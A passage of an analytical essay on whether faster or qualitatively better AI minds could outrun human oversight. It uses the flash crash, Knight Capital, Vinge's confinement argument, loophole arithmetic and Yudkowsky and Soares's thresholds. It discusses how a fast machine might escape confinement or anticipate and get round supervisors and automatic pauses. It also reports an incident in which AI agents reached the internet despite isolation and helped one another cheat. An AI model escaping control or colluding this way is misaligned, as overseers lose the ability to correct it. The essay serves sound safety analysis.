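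If a quality superintelligence is a computer program, it seems to be no more than a very fast mind, which is an even stronger claim than Bostrom's. According to the theory of computation, anyone with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation by hand, one simple step at a time. A person could therefore, in principle, run the program with a pencil and get the same answers.

If the program did as much calculating as a brain, one second of its thought would involve 10¹⁵ steps. At one step a second, the person with the pencil would need about 32 million years to work through them. A person a million times faster would still need 32 years. People also make mistakes, though careful checking could catch most of them.

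A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to supply the program. A monkey with an unimaginably powerful computer might know that it wanted unlimited bananas, but it couldn't tell the computer how to get them. People would do better, but they too would be limited by their ability to work out which program solves their problem. The pencil argument shows that a person could follow a better mind's procedure, which takes no insight, but it doesn't show that the person could ever have had the insight to find it.

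### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a better kind of mind can exist. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. He writes that superhuman minds as such are impossible, and that there can only be more automation, which would let the existing kind of human thinking run faster and with more working memory (quoted by a reader in the discussion below Häggström (2022), *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*). He therefore accepts that speed superintelligence is possible but denies that quality superintelligence is.

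David Deutsch gave the argument in two parts when the podcaster Patel interviewed him in *David Deutsch*. The first part, about hardware, is that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people can overcome both limits with the technology they would use to build a faster machine. The second part is about concepts. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's answer at length. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper always have. He regards the claim that we lack something else as little better than an appeal to the supernatural, because it would mean that part of the world is inexplicable.

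This last step is too quick, because quantum theory is inexplicable to chimpanzees without being supernatural. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees aren't explainers. He thinks the ability to explain arrived in a single jump, which people have made and no other animal has. He would then agree with Vinge about the dog and disagree only about whether there is another jump to come. But he calls the single jump a tentative assumption, and it is hard to see how people could rule out a second one, since by definition they couldn't think of whatever lay beyond it.

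*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, in Philosophy Now, supports Deutsch. It argues that human-level intelligence required a break in evolution, and that natural selection cannot raise intelligence beyond that level because it cannot detect further improvements. That may be a good reason not to expect superintelligent aliens, but it doesn't rule out superintelligent AI, because engineers can select for whatever they can measure.

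### Replies to Deutsch

Patel asked Deutsch why, if everyone is a universal explainer, some people find simple tasks so difficult. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, the difference is in people's ideas, not their brains. He compared such people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch said that parents might treat children differently because of some trait, which he didn't name, that nobody had thought to control for. In an essay, Patel rejected the theory because it cannot explain "why some animals are smart and some humans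 are stupid".

Other critics point out that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. Notebooks help, but if somebody needs a warehouse full of them to hold an idea, the understanding may belong to the person and the warehouse together. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts that, with gradual improvements to his brain, his future self could understand anything. But that self would by then have a better mind, and could not explain what it understood to his present self, just as he could not have explained the physics of semiconductors to himself in kindergarten.

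Deutsch concludes that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense", but Häggström thinks the whole argument misses the point. He objects that people have plenty of shortcomings now, so machines could still become able to exterminate them, and that would be an important inequality. He adds that, by Deutsch's reasoning, he himself could not lose at chess to the world champion Magnus Carlsen, because he is a universal explainer. The person he was debating denied that Deutsch had argued this. Deutsch could reply that Häggström might match Carlsen after enough study and with enough extra memory, but the game would be over by then.

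Even if Deutsch is right about what people could eventually understand, a machine with better ideas and methods would have an advantage until people caught up. During that time, it would affect them just as a quality superintelligence would.

Deutsch has another reason to doubt the paperclip maximiser. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not about turning given motivations into actions. On this view, a machine that could never question its goal of making paperclips would not be a general intelligence. This resembles Müller and Cannon's objection, and one can again reply that a machine might escape human control using only skill at finding means to a fixed end.

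### Where today's systems stand

Current AI systems are faster than people at many tasks, but their most striking feature is how many can work at once. The 2024 essay's figure of 50 tokens a second was an estimate for ordinary chips, and companies such as Groq and Cerebras have built specialised chips to reduce the delay. *LLMs can be faster*, an essay from 2025, recommends their demonstrations to anyone who wants a feel for superfast intelligence. It argues that AI systems could become much faster than people even if they never become much more intelligent, because no law of physics limits thought to human speed.

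In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents on a message board each sent about ten messages or files a day. A company would have taken years to recruit and train that many staff, but nearly all of these agents were copies of one model and started with the same skills. They divided up the work and shared what they learned, as Bostrom's collective form requires, although nobody had organised them.

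Quality is harder to measure than speed. METR's time horizon is a rough guide to quality, because it depends on how long tasks take people, not the model. Running the same model on a faster chip wouldn't change its score. By METR's usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours, whereas two and a half years earlier the chip engineer had expected models to go wrong within minutes. But the measure mostly covers software tasks, and long tasks don't always need deep thought. A model could raise its score by making fewer careless mistakes, without having any ideas that a person couldn't have.

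## What would make a faster mind dangerous?

Given enough time, people could understand everything that a merely faster mind did, but Wiener explained in 1960 that they might understand it too late. He allowed that, in principle, people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But they might do so only years or even generations after the machine had finished. He compared them to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react and stop it. A machine no more intelligent than its makers can therefore escape correction, because their criticism may have no effect until "long after it is relevant".

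He also compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nerves. The patient's muscles work, but he gets no signals about his body's position, so he cannot stand. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it.

If a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast as its overseer, a one-hour review gives it 1,000 hours of thought, or 25 forty-hour weeks. If the overseer leaves at five o'clock on Friday and comes back at nine on Monday, the machine has had 64,000 hours, or 32 years of full-time work. Checking work usually takes less time than doing it, but an overseer who could check ten hours of work in one hour would still get through only 1% of what the machine produced in that time.

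The overseer could instead restore control by making the machine stop for approval after each hour of its own thought, which takes 3.6 seconds of real time. But if each review takes an hour, the machine does about one hour of work per hour, so it is no faster than a person.

Wiener warned about action that is both fast and irrevocable. If people can undo what a machine has done, criticism is still useful even when it comes late.

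### Can slow keepers hold a fast prisoner?

The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that they could find a way out over years of their own time. At that speed, one hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner.

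Vinge relied on intuition here, and more time to think doesn't necessarily give the prisoner more chances to learn. A master who takes one minute to answer a question keeps the prisoner waiting for almost two years. The prisoner could plan each message very carefully, but would get at most 60 answers in those 114 years. Some locks would also hold however long the prisoner thought. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and guessing a million times faster is like shortening the key by only 20 bits.

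But the prisoner would look for a careless master or a flaw in the software, and it could study the software without waiting for anyone. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate reached the internet without anything close to a millionfold speed advantage. Vinge's conclusion is plausible if the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, but less certain at 1,000 times, when it has six weeks of thinking time for each of their hours.

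Vinge also rejected the alternative of building strict rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous version.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

Financial markets already contain programs that act much faster than the people who supervise them, and two accidents show what can happen. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains the earlier one. It was written by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

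At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when prices were already falling, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same group had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts in an earlier sale of this kind.

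Volume was a poor proxy for how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In an invented example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program's target is to sell 4,500. If the other programs then trade twice as much among themselves, the target rises to 9,000, although there are no new buyers.

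Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price of the E-Mini fell by about 3%. Over 14 seconds in the next minute, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell by another 1.7%. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With hardly any buyers or sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock, and the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

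The regulators' staffs published their explanation almost five months later, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that it did not convince everyone in the business. The five-second pause had worked without anyone understanding the cause. People had designed it in advance, and it acted as fast as the programs it stopped.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, had no such brake on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for the system that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and that server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped the old code once a customer's order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the old code afterwards.

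When the market opened, orders meant for the new code set off the old code on the eighth server. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the old code had no stopping point. In response to 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

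Between 8:01 a.m. and the opening of the market at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too.

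Someone could have disconnected the system in far less than 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, and they didn't yet know what was wrong. They were in the position of Wiener's patient with ataxia. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without a diagnosis. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At the average rate, the position would have passed that limit within a second.

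The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

These two accidents support Wiener's claim that a machine doesn't have to be clever to outrun its supervisors. In both, a simple program followed its rule, and people understood the consequences only afterwards. But neither program detected that people were trying to stop it. Knight's staff made things worse by mistake, not because the code resisted them.

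A fast mind with a goal could take advantage of its supervisors' confusion. In Knight's 45 minutes, a mind 1,000 times faster than a human's would have the equivalent of 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks, to predict what the staff would try and prepare for it. The exchange's five-second pause stopped the trading, but such a mind could have done 83 minutes of planning in that time. An automatic pause would protect people only if it also stopped the mind from thinking, or if the mind had not already found a way round it.

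### Waiting for the physical world

Both accidents happened in electronic markets, where an order takes effect almost as soon as a program sends it. Most of the world is much slower. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, bases an objection on this slowness in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He says "not much" would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

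Thinkism is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. The discovery would require experiments, which take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than reality, but people still have to check them against reality. Kelly's later version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that solving problems also takes data, experience and creativity.

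A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much the waiting matters. If a share f of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world, and thought becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a project takes people ten years, nine of thinking and one of waiting, so f is 0.1. With s at 1,000, the thinking takes a little over three days, but the waiting still takes a year. The whole project goes 9.9 times faster, and no speed of thought could make it more than 10 times faster.

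| Share of time spent waiting | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Thought a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| A hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| A thousandth | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

(The figures are rounded.) If half the time goes on waiting, a millionfold gain in speed is worth little more than a tenfold one.

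Kelly doesn't deny that AI would speed up science, but Michael Anissimov, a writer on the future of AI, thinks he underestimates how much. In *Think Twice* (2013), Anissimov argues that a machine could reduce the waiting by doing experiments faster, doing them more efficiently, doing many at once, or choosing more useful ones. Laboratory robots already run large numbers of biological and chemical tests in parallel.

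Suppose the year of waiting in the ten-year project consists of 100 experiments, run one after another. If the machine can run ten at a time, the waiting falls to 36.5 days and the whole project takes about 40 days, 92 times faster than before. This works only if the machine has enough equipment and the experiments don't depend on one another's results.

Anissimov's example is the Second World War, which he credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. He guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, although physical processes in cells and metals were no faster. Work on some of these inventions had begun earlier, and he admits that the figure is subjective. Even if it is right, a three- or fourfold gain is well within what Kelly's objection allows.

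### A room where a day lasts a year

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen uses a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* to examine the same problem. A year passes inside the room for every day outside, a speed-up factor of 365, but nobody inside can leave early, send a message or fetch anything they forgot to bring.

Programmers and stock-market researchers might still find the room worth paying for, as long as they brought all their files. A researcher whose only laptop died would be stuck for the rest of the year, and a group could waste months on a mistake an outsider would have noticed at once. Doctors could not test a drug on patients from inside the room. Programmers who came out with a year's worth of improvements would still have to test them in the real world. Gwern concludes that such rooms would change the world little.

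A brain emulation would escape most of these drawbacks. It could stay connected to the internet, and although a one-second page load would feel like six minutes, it could do something else while it waited. It could also rely on the outside world's power stations and chip factories, alter itself in ways that people can't, and earn a dozen PhDs without growing old. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing the room rather than an emulation.

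If that is right, keepers who isolate a fast machine for safety lose much of what made it worth building, which gives them a reason to connect it to the outside world.

The delay formula also gives people a reason to stop checking a faster mind's work. Gwern points out that as software gets faster, the people using it account for a growing share of the total time, eventually nearly all of it. If human review makes up the tenth of a project that faster thought cannot speed up, removing the reviewers raises the overall speedup from 9.9 times to 1,000 times. A firm that kept its reviewers would be about 100 times slower than a rival that didn't. Physical delays therefore protect people, but people are tempted to give up control to avoid the delay caused by their own supervision.

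### Harm that doesn't have to wait

Physical delay doesn't protect against harm done entirely in software. A machine that breaks into computers, copies itself, moves money or destroys records waits for almost nothing, so the bottom row of the table roughly describes it. Knight lost $460 million through software alone. Harm that depends on persuading people is slower, because they have to read the messages and make up their minds.

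Some harms begin in software and end in the physical world. The imagined agent that loosened an electricity grid's safety limits could do so in an instant, though the blackout might come months later. A paperclip maximiser would need mines and factories, which take years to build. But it might escape human control first, mostly through software, and then have time to build them.

Delays help people only if they notice that something is wrong. The same delays also slow their work on defences, and they think more slowly. Suppose a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people finishes a ten-year weapons programme in one year. It has sped up the work only tenfold, but it is still nine years ahead of any rival that started at the same time and needs the full ten years.

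The forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* imagines a colony of brain emulations that share the same values. They could run many fast copies of themselves, coordinate unusually well and test drugs and surgery on the copies. The writer guesses that they could use simulated laboratories to work out how to end the world, without first becoming much more intelligent. Kelly's objection applies to the laboratories, since the colony would have to check its simulated results against real matter.

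According to one reply to the post, the machine it describes is not really human-level, because a colony as capable as all of humanity, with perfect coordination, is already a superintelligence. Its second point is that computers might run human-level minds fifty times slower than people for decades. That is a reason to doubt that such a colony will exist soon, but the colony would still be dangerous if it did exist.

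### What more time would not bring

A mind that differed from a human one only in speed would still have human limitations. Some problems grow so quickly that extra time hardly helps. A chess player who examined all of the roughly 30 moves available at each turn would see only about four turns further ahead with a millionfold speed-up. To do better, the player would need a good way to choose which moves to ignore.

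New ideas do not always come with time. Anissimov points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. He uses the example to show that people can miss an invention they already have the means to make, and that a great intelligence might not. But the example is also a reason not to expect too much from speed, because the ancient world had many centuries and millions of minds. A sped-up Roman might have missed the balloon for just as long in his own time. However, few Romans can have been trying to fly, and a machine that worked on the problem without a break might have done better.

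Anissimov's other example is a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon made of only 42 pixels. People are extremely good at recognising faces because they have mental machinery specialised for it. Anissimov suggests that a mind with machinery equally well suited to unfamiliar scientific data might make discoveries from far less evidence than people need. A faster human mind would recognise Napoleon sooner, but it would still lack such machinery for chemistry. It could write software to help, as people do, if it could work out what the software should look for.

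Human limitations would also make the machine's plans easier to anticipate. People could think of anything it could, so its keepers could look for escape routes and weaknesses before switching it on. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, a thousand people could do as much thinking per hour, though they would have to divide up the work. At a million times human speed, 500 people would have to work full-time for a year to match one hour of its thinking.

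## What would make a better mind dangerous?

A better mind, unlike a merely faster one, could have ideas that no person would ever have. Its designers couldn't rule those ideas out in advance, and they might not see the danger even if the machine showed them its plan.

Nobody can give a direct example of a strategy that no person could think of, because describing it would require having thought of it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer instead uses an analogy in which ants can shape what people want. The ants fear anteaters, so they make people deeply satisfied by killing one near a colony. People respond by breeding anteaters on farms that cover much of the land. They release each animal right beside a colony and spear it, although it sometimes eats many ants first.

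This is literal optimisation, as in the paperclip story, but Conitzer points out that the paperclip maximiser's ending seems obvious once someone has described the machine, and its designers could blame themselves for missing it. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards, because ants have no concept of farming. Conitzer thinks people might likewise never know what a superintelligence had done to them.

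Conitzer also considers a version in which the ants allow people to take only actions that ants recognise. People may study whatever they like, but when a fungus infects the ants, people can only lead the sick ones away from the colony. An antifungal drug is not allowed because it is too far beyond anything ants understand, so many colonies collapse. The rule gives up most of the benefit of having such capable helpers, and it might not even be safe. Conitzer suggests that people could still lead ants towards an anteater to enjoy killing the anteater at the last moment.

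### One loophole in a million

Some simple arithmetic shows what speed can and cannot do here. Suppose that one strategy in a million satisfies a machine's proxy objective and ruins everything else. If the machine examines n strategies at random, its chance of finding at least one such loophole is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

A mind at human speed examines 1,000 strategies in the time available, and faster minds examine proportionately more.

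| Speed-up factor | Strategies examined | Chance of finding a loophole | Chance if the loophole needs a concept the mind cannot form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 63% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 99.995% | 0 |

If the loophole scores best on the proxy, the machine will use it, unless greater insight has also given it better ethics.

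When a mind has the concepts it needs, speed and quality can substitute for each other. A better mind might know where to look well enough that one in a hundred of the strategies it examined was a loophole. It would then have a 99.996% chance of finding one after only 1,000 strategies, about the same chance as the mind that is 10,000 times faster. In the last column, only a better mind can reach the loophole, and no amount of speed helps.

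How often the last column applies depends on what "cannot form" means. Nobody in 1500 had the concept of a radio wave, but people with much the same brains formed it later. If a concept would take one person 500 years of work, a mind 10,000 times faster would need about 18 days. The chance stays at zero only for concepts the mind could never form, and Deutsch denies that there are any. The example also overstates the benefit of speed by treating every strategy as independent. A real mind has habits, so its ten million strategies might be variations on a few hundred ideas.

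Designers could search for loopholes first. Ten thousand people who examined 1,000 strategies each would also get through ten million. If there are a billion possible strategies and 1,000 of them are loopholes, the team would find only about ten. The machine would also find about ten, and there is roughly a 90% chance that none of them would be on the team's list. A list of forbidden strategies is therefore poor protection even against a mind that is merely fast.

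People have a better chance of catching a harmful plan if the machine has to propose it before acting. They have the concepts to see what is wrong with a fast mind's plan. In the electricity grid that Marklund and colleagues imagine, for example, the designers could have forbidden the trick with the safety limits once they had seen it. But if a better mind's plan depends on a concept people lack, they might read it and approve it.

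### What a chimpanzee could not foresee

People often illustrate this danger by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can learn to keep away from hunters, but it cannot guess that people will clear its forest to grow a crop for sale on another continent, because it has no concept of trade. It could watch the whole clearance without learning why it was happening.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the comparison misleads people in several ways. He traces the gap between chimps and humans largely to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves. Humans went from having neither to having both, which can happen only once. Physics already predicts the motion of the planets. A better mind could make those predictions more accurate, but that would be a much smaller step than developing physics in the first place.

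Vinding also denies that the gap is mainly a matter of individual brains. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and the earliest humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics if anyone had been there to teach them. Since so much of the gap came from culture that took thousands of years to build up, he doubts that improving one machine would produce a comparable leap by itself. This is a good objection to explaining the gap by brain size alone. However, a machine trained on human writing starts with our culture, so it doesn't need thousands of years to build one.

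Vinding also argues that people can think abstractly about minds unlike their own. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have whole sciences of the mind. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says that he could use physics to calculate how much computing a computer built around an entire star could do, and game theory to predict that patterns of information inside it would compete for its resources.

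But someone can understand a mind in general terms and still fail to anticipate its plans. A beginner playing chess against the world champion knows the rules and knows that the champion wants to win, but cannot foresee the move that will beat him. Naam's calculation would show the limits of what the machine could do, but not which of the possible actions it would choose.

Because people can think abstractly, they can notice that they don't understand a plan and refuse it for that reason, which neither chimpanzees nor Conitzer's ants can do. But people might not keep refusing, since the plans could include cures for diseases.

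### Thresholds in intelligence

The best-known case that a better mind would be fatal is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it.

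Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from chimpanzees than Vinding does. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from their book's online supplement, they observe that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Humans have no extra engineering module that would explain why they can reach the moon. Human brains are wired somewhat differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main anatomical difference is that they are three or four times larger. Brains grew gradually in the human lineage, yet a huge gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence of at least one threshold, a point where slightly more of the same thing has a very different effect.

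Their model is nuclear fission, in which each neutron can release further neutrons. Suppose a reaction begins with a million neutrons. If each generation is 0.99 times as large as the one before, about 43 are left after 1,000 generations, but if each is 1.01 times as large, there are about 21 billion. A little more uranium is enough to turn the first case into the second, although the physics is the same.

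Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the thresholds are for AI. For people, the threshold may have been communication, abstract concepts, or a mix of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. AI systems have had some command of language from the beginning, so it may not be a threshold for them, but long-term memory or the ability to build better AI systems could be. Size alone is a poor guide. They cite an unofficial estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 was about a thousand times larger than GPT-2, released four years earlier. That amounts to five fourfold increases in a row, none of which set one model apart from the rest as people are set apart from chimpanzees. They say that the next such increase might be enough, or that AI might need an entirely different design and a decade of research.

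They also say that their main argument doesn't depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them because, if they exist, people would have less warning.

Thresholds would also weaken the evidence from testing. In the example with a million strategies, a model that cannot form the concept needed to find the loophole will never find it, however many trials its developers run. Its perfect record is no evidence of how a successor that can form the concept would behave. If models improved gradually, developers might catch clumsy versions of the strategy first.

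A better mind could also quickly become a faster one. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI system that needs a large share of the world's computing power. If it were clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, there might soon be a thousand smarter-than-human systems thinking thousands of times faster than people. They argue that there is plenty of room to improve efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

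This argument rests heavily on one example from evolution, the divide between chimpanzees and humans. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, thinks it a "genuinely open question" whether a similar divide lies between people and future AI, and has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that it does. Vinding's account of culture offers another explanation for the human case, in which the decisive change was as much in how people learned from one another as in their individual brains.

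### Reasoning that nobody has read, and reasoning that nobody can read

Suppose a fast mind keeps a record of its reasoning in plain language. The people overseeing it could divide up the reading, run the machine more slowly, or replay the part that worried them. Most of the record may go unread because reading it takes so much work, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found, but people could understand any page of it.

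Extra time to study a better mind's reasoning, even in a slow replay, may not help people understand it. They could check each step, just as the person with a pencil could carry out each step of any program, and still not see what the steps were for. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in 2023 when it announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* quotes the company's statement that "humans won’t be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

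The contrast is less sharp in practice. People can follow a fast mind that has been slowed down only if it reasons in a form they can read and records its real reasons. The raw arithmetic inside a neural network is just as hard to understand at one step a second as at a billion, even if the network thinks no better than a person. A better mind might also be able to teach. Conitzer describes a modest kind of superintelligence that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study and with some help from AI. With a lot of effort, people could still weigh in on its decisions.

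Conitzer doubts that the gap would be so small. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limits of human comprehension, because people still lack a good intuitive grasp of it a century after its development. But physicists can test its predictions very precisely without that grasp, so people may be able to check an answer whose reasoning they can't follow.

### Answers that are easy to check

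Some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that anyone can check. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses factoring as its example. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 work in a minute with a pencil. The check is just as reliable if the numbers came from a superintelligence that wanted to deceive us.

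The essay distinguishes between checking an output and checking the process that produced it. People usually do both, as when they read a report and consider who wrote it. The more an AI system can deceive its overseers, or work in areas they cannot follow, the less they can rely on examining the output themselves. Even so, the essay argues that with help from AI systems they have good reason to trust, people could probably recognise a working cancer cure or solar cell, at least by the standards they normally apply. They would still need some check on the process, in case the system had faked the data or interfered with the measuring instruments. Some of the most valuable work might also lie in new fields where no available check would work.

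This weakens the argument from unforeseeable strategies, because people can use a plan they couldn't have invented. But a cancer cure is harder to check than a pair of factors. Multiplying the factors tests everything that matters about them, while a clinical trial tests only whether patients recover and whether they suffer the side effects that doctors thought to look for. A drug that cured its patients and harmed their children would pass any trial that followed only the patients. No short test can show that a drug does nothing terrible, and a better mind is more likely than a fast one to find solutions with harms that nobody thought to test for. The loophole in the one-in-a-million example passes its test by definition, since it satisfies the proxy and causes damage that the proxy doesn't measure.

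Machines could also check one another. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates' business plans, but might get them to criticise one another's plans until the dispute came down to basic facts that a child could verify. This would work against a better mind only if its critics were good enough to find a flaw, honest enough to report it and able to explain it in terms people could check. The agents in the Hugging Face incident helped one another to cheat without anyone asking them to, so designers can't assume that critics will be independent.

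People could also avoid the problem by not building the better mind. The Effective Altruism Forum essay says that large numbers of fast AI agents, each only somewhat smarter than a person, could plausibly provide many of the benefits of superintelligence, and that using them would probably be "notably safer".

### What no mind can predict

Even a much better mind might not be able to plan very far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this from chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast is soon worthless unless the starting measurements were perfect. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

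In AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off one of the table's round disks. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Someone who measured the ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. To predict 12, they would need 10,000 times the precision. Each further bounce requires another fivefold improvement, which thermal noise and quantum effects eventually make impossible for both a faster mind and a better one.

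Heninger and Johnson think the limit chaos puts on prediction may protect people from manipulation. Neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects human behaviour. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. A machine could not then test thousands of sentences on a simulated person and choose the one certain to work. It could still use general knowledge of how people tend to respond, as advertisers do. Heninger and Johnson accept that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

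AI Impacts also uses chaos to dismiss stories in which a confined machine says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice, which affects the next person the keeper meets, and so on until somebody builds a deadly factory. No mind could predict such a chain. But according to a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Many harmful plans don't require such predictions. Someone who throws a glass at a wall knows that the glass will break, even though they can't predict where the pieces will land.

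*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* says that arguments from chaos often rule out too much. If unpredictability made effective planning impossible, people couldn't plan effectively either. An argument that a better mind would have little advantage would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which would also rule out much further human progress. The essay adds that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A pinball player who can't predict the ball can try to keep it away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

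### Does more intelligence bring less and less?

Even without chaos, a better mind might gain little, because intelligence itself may have diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet conjectured this in March 2026, according to the economics blog Noahpinion. Others blame AI's slow economic impact on bottlenecks such as governance, which would delay the benefits of intelligence without making further intelligence less useful.

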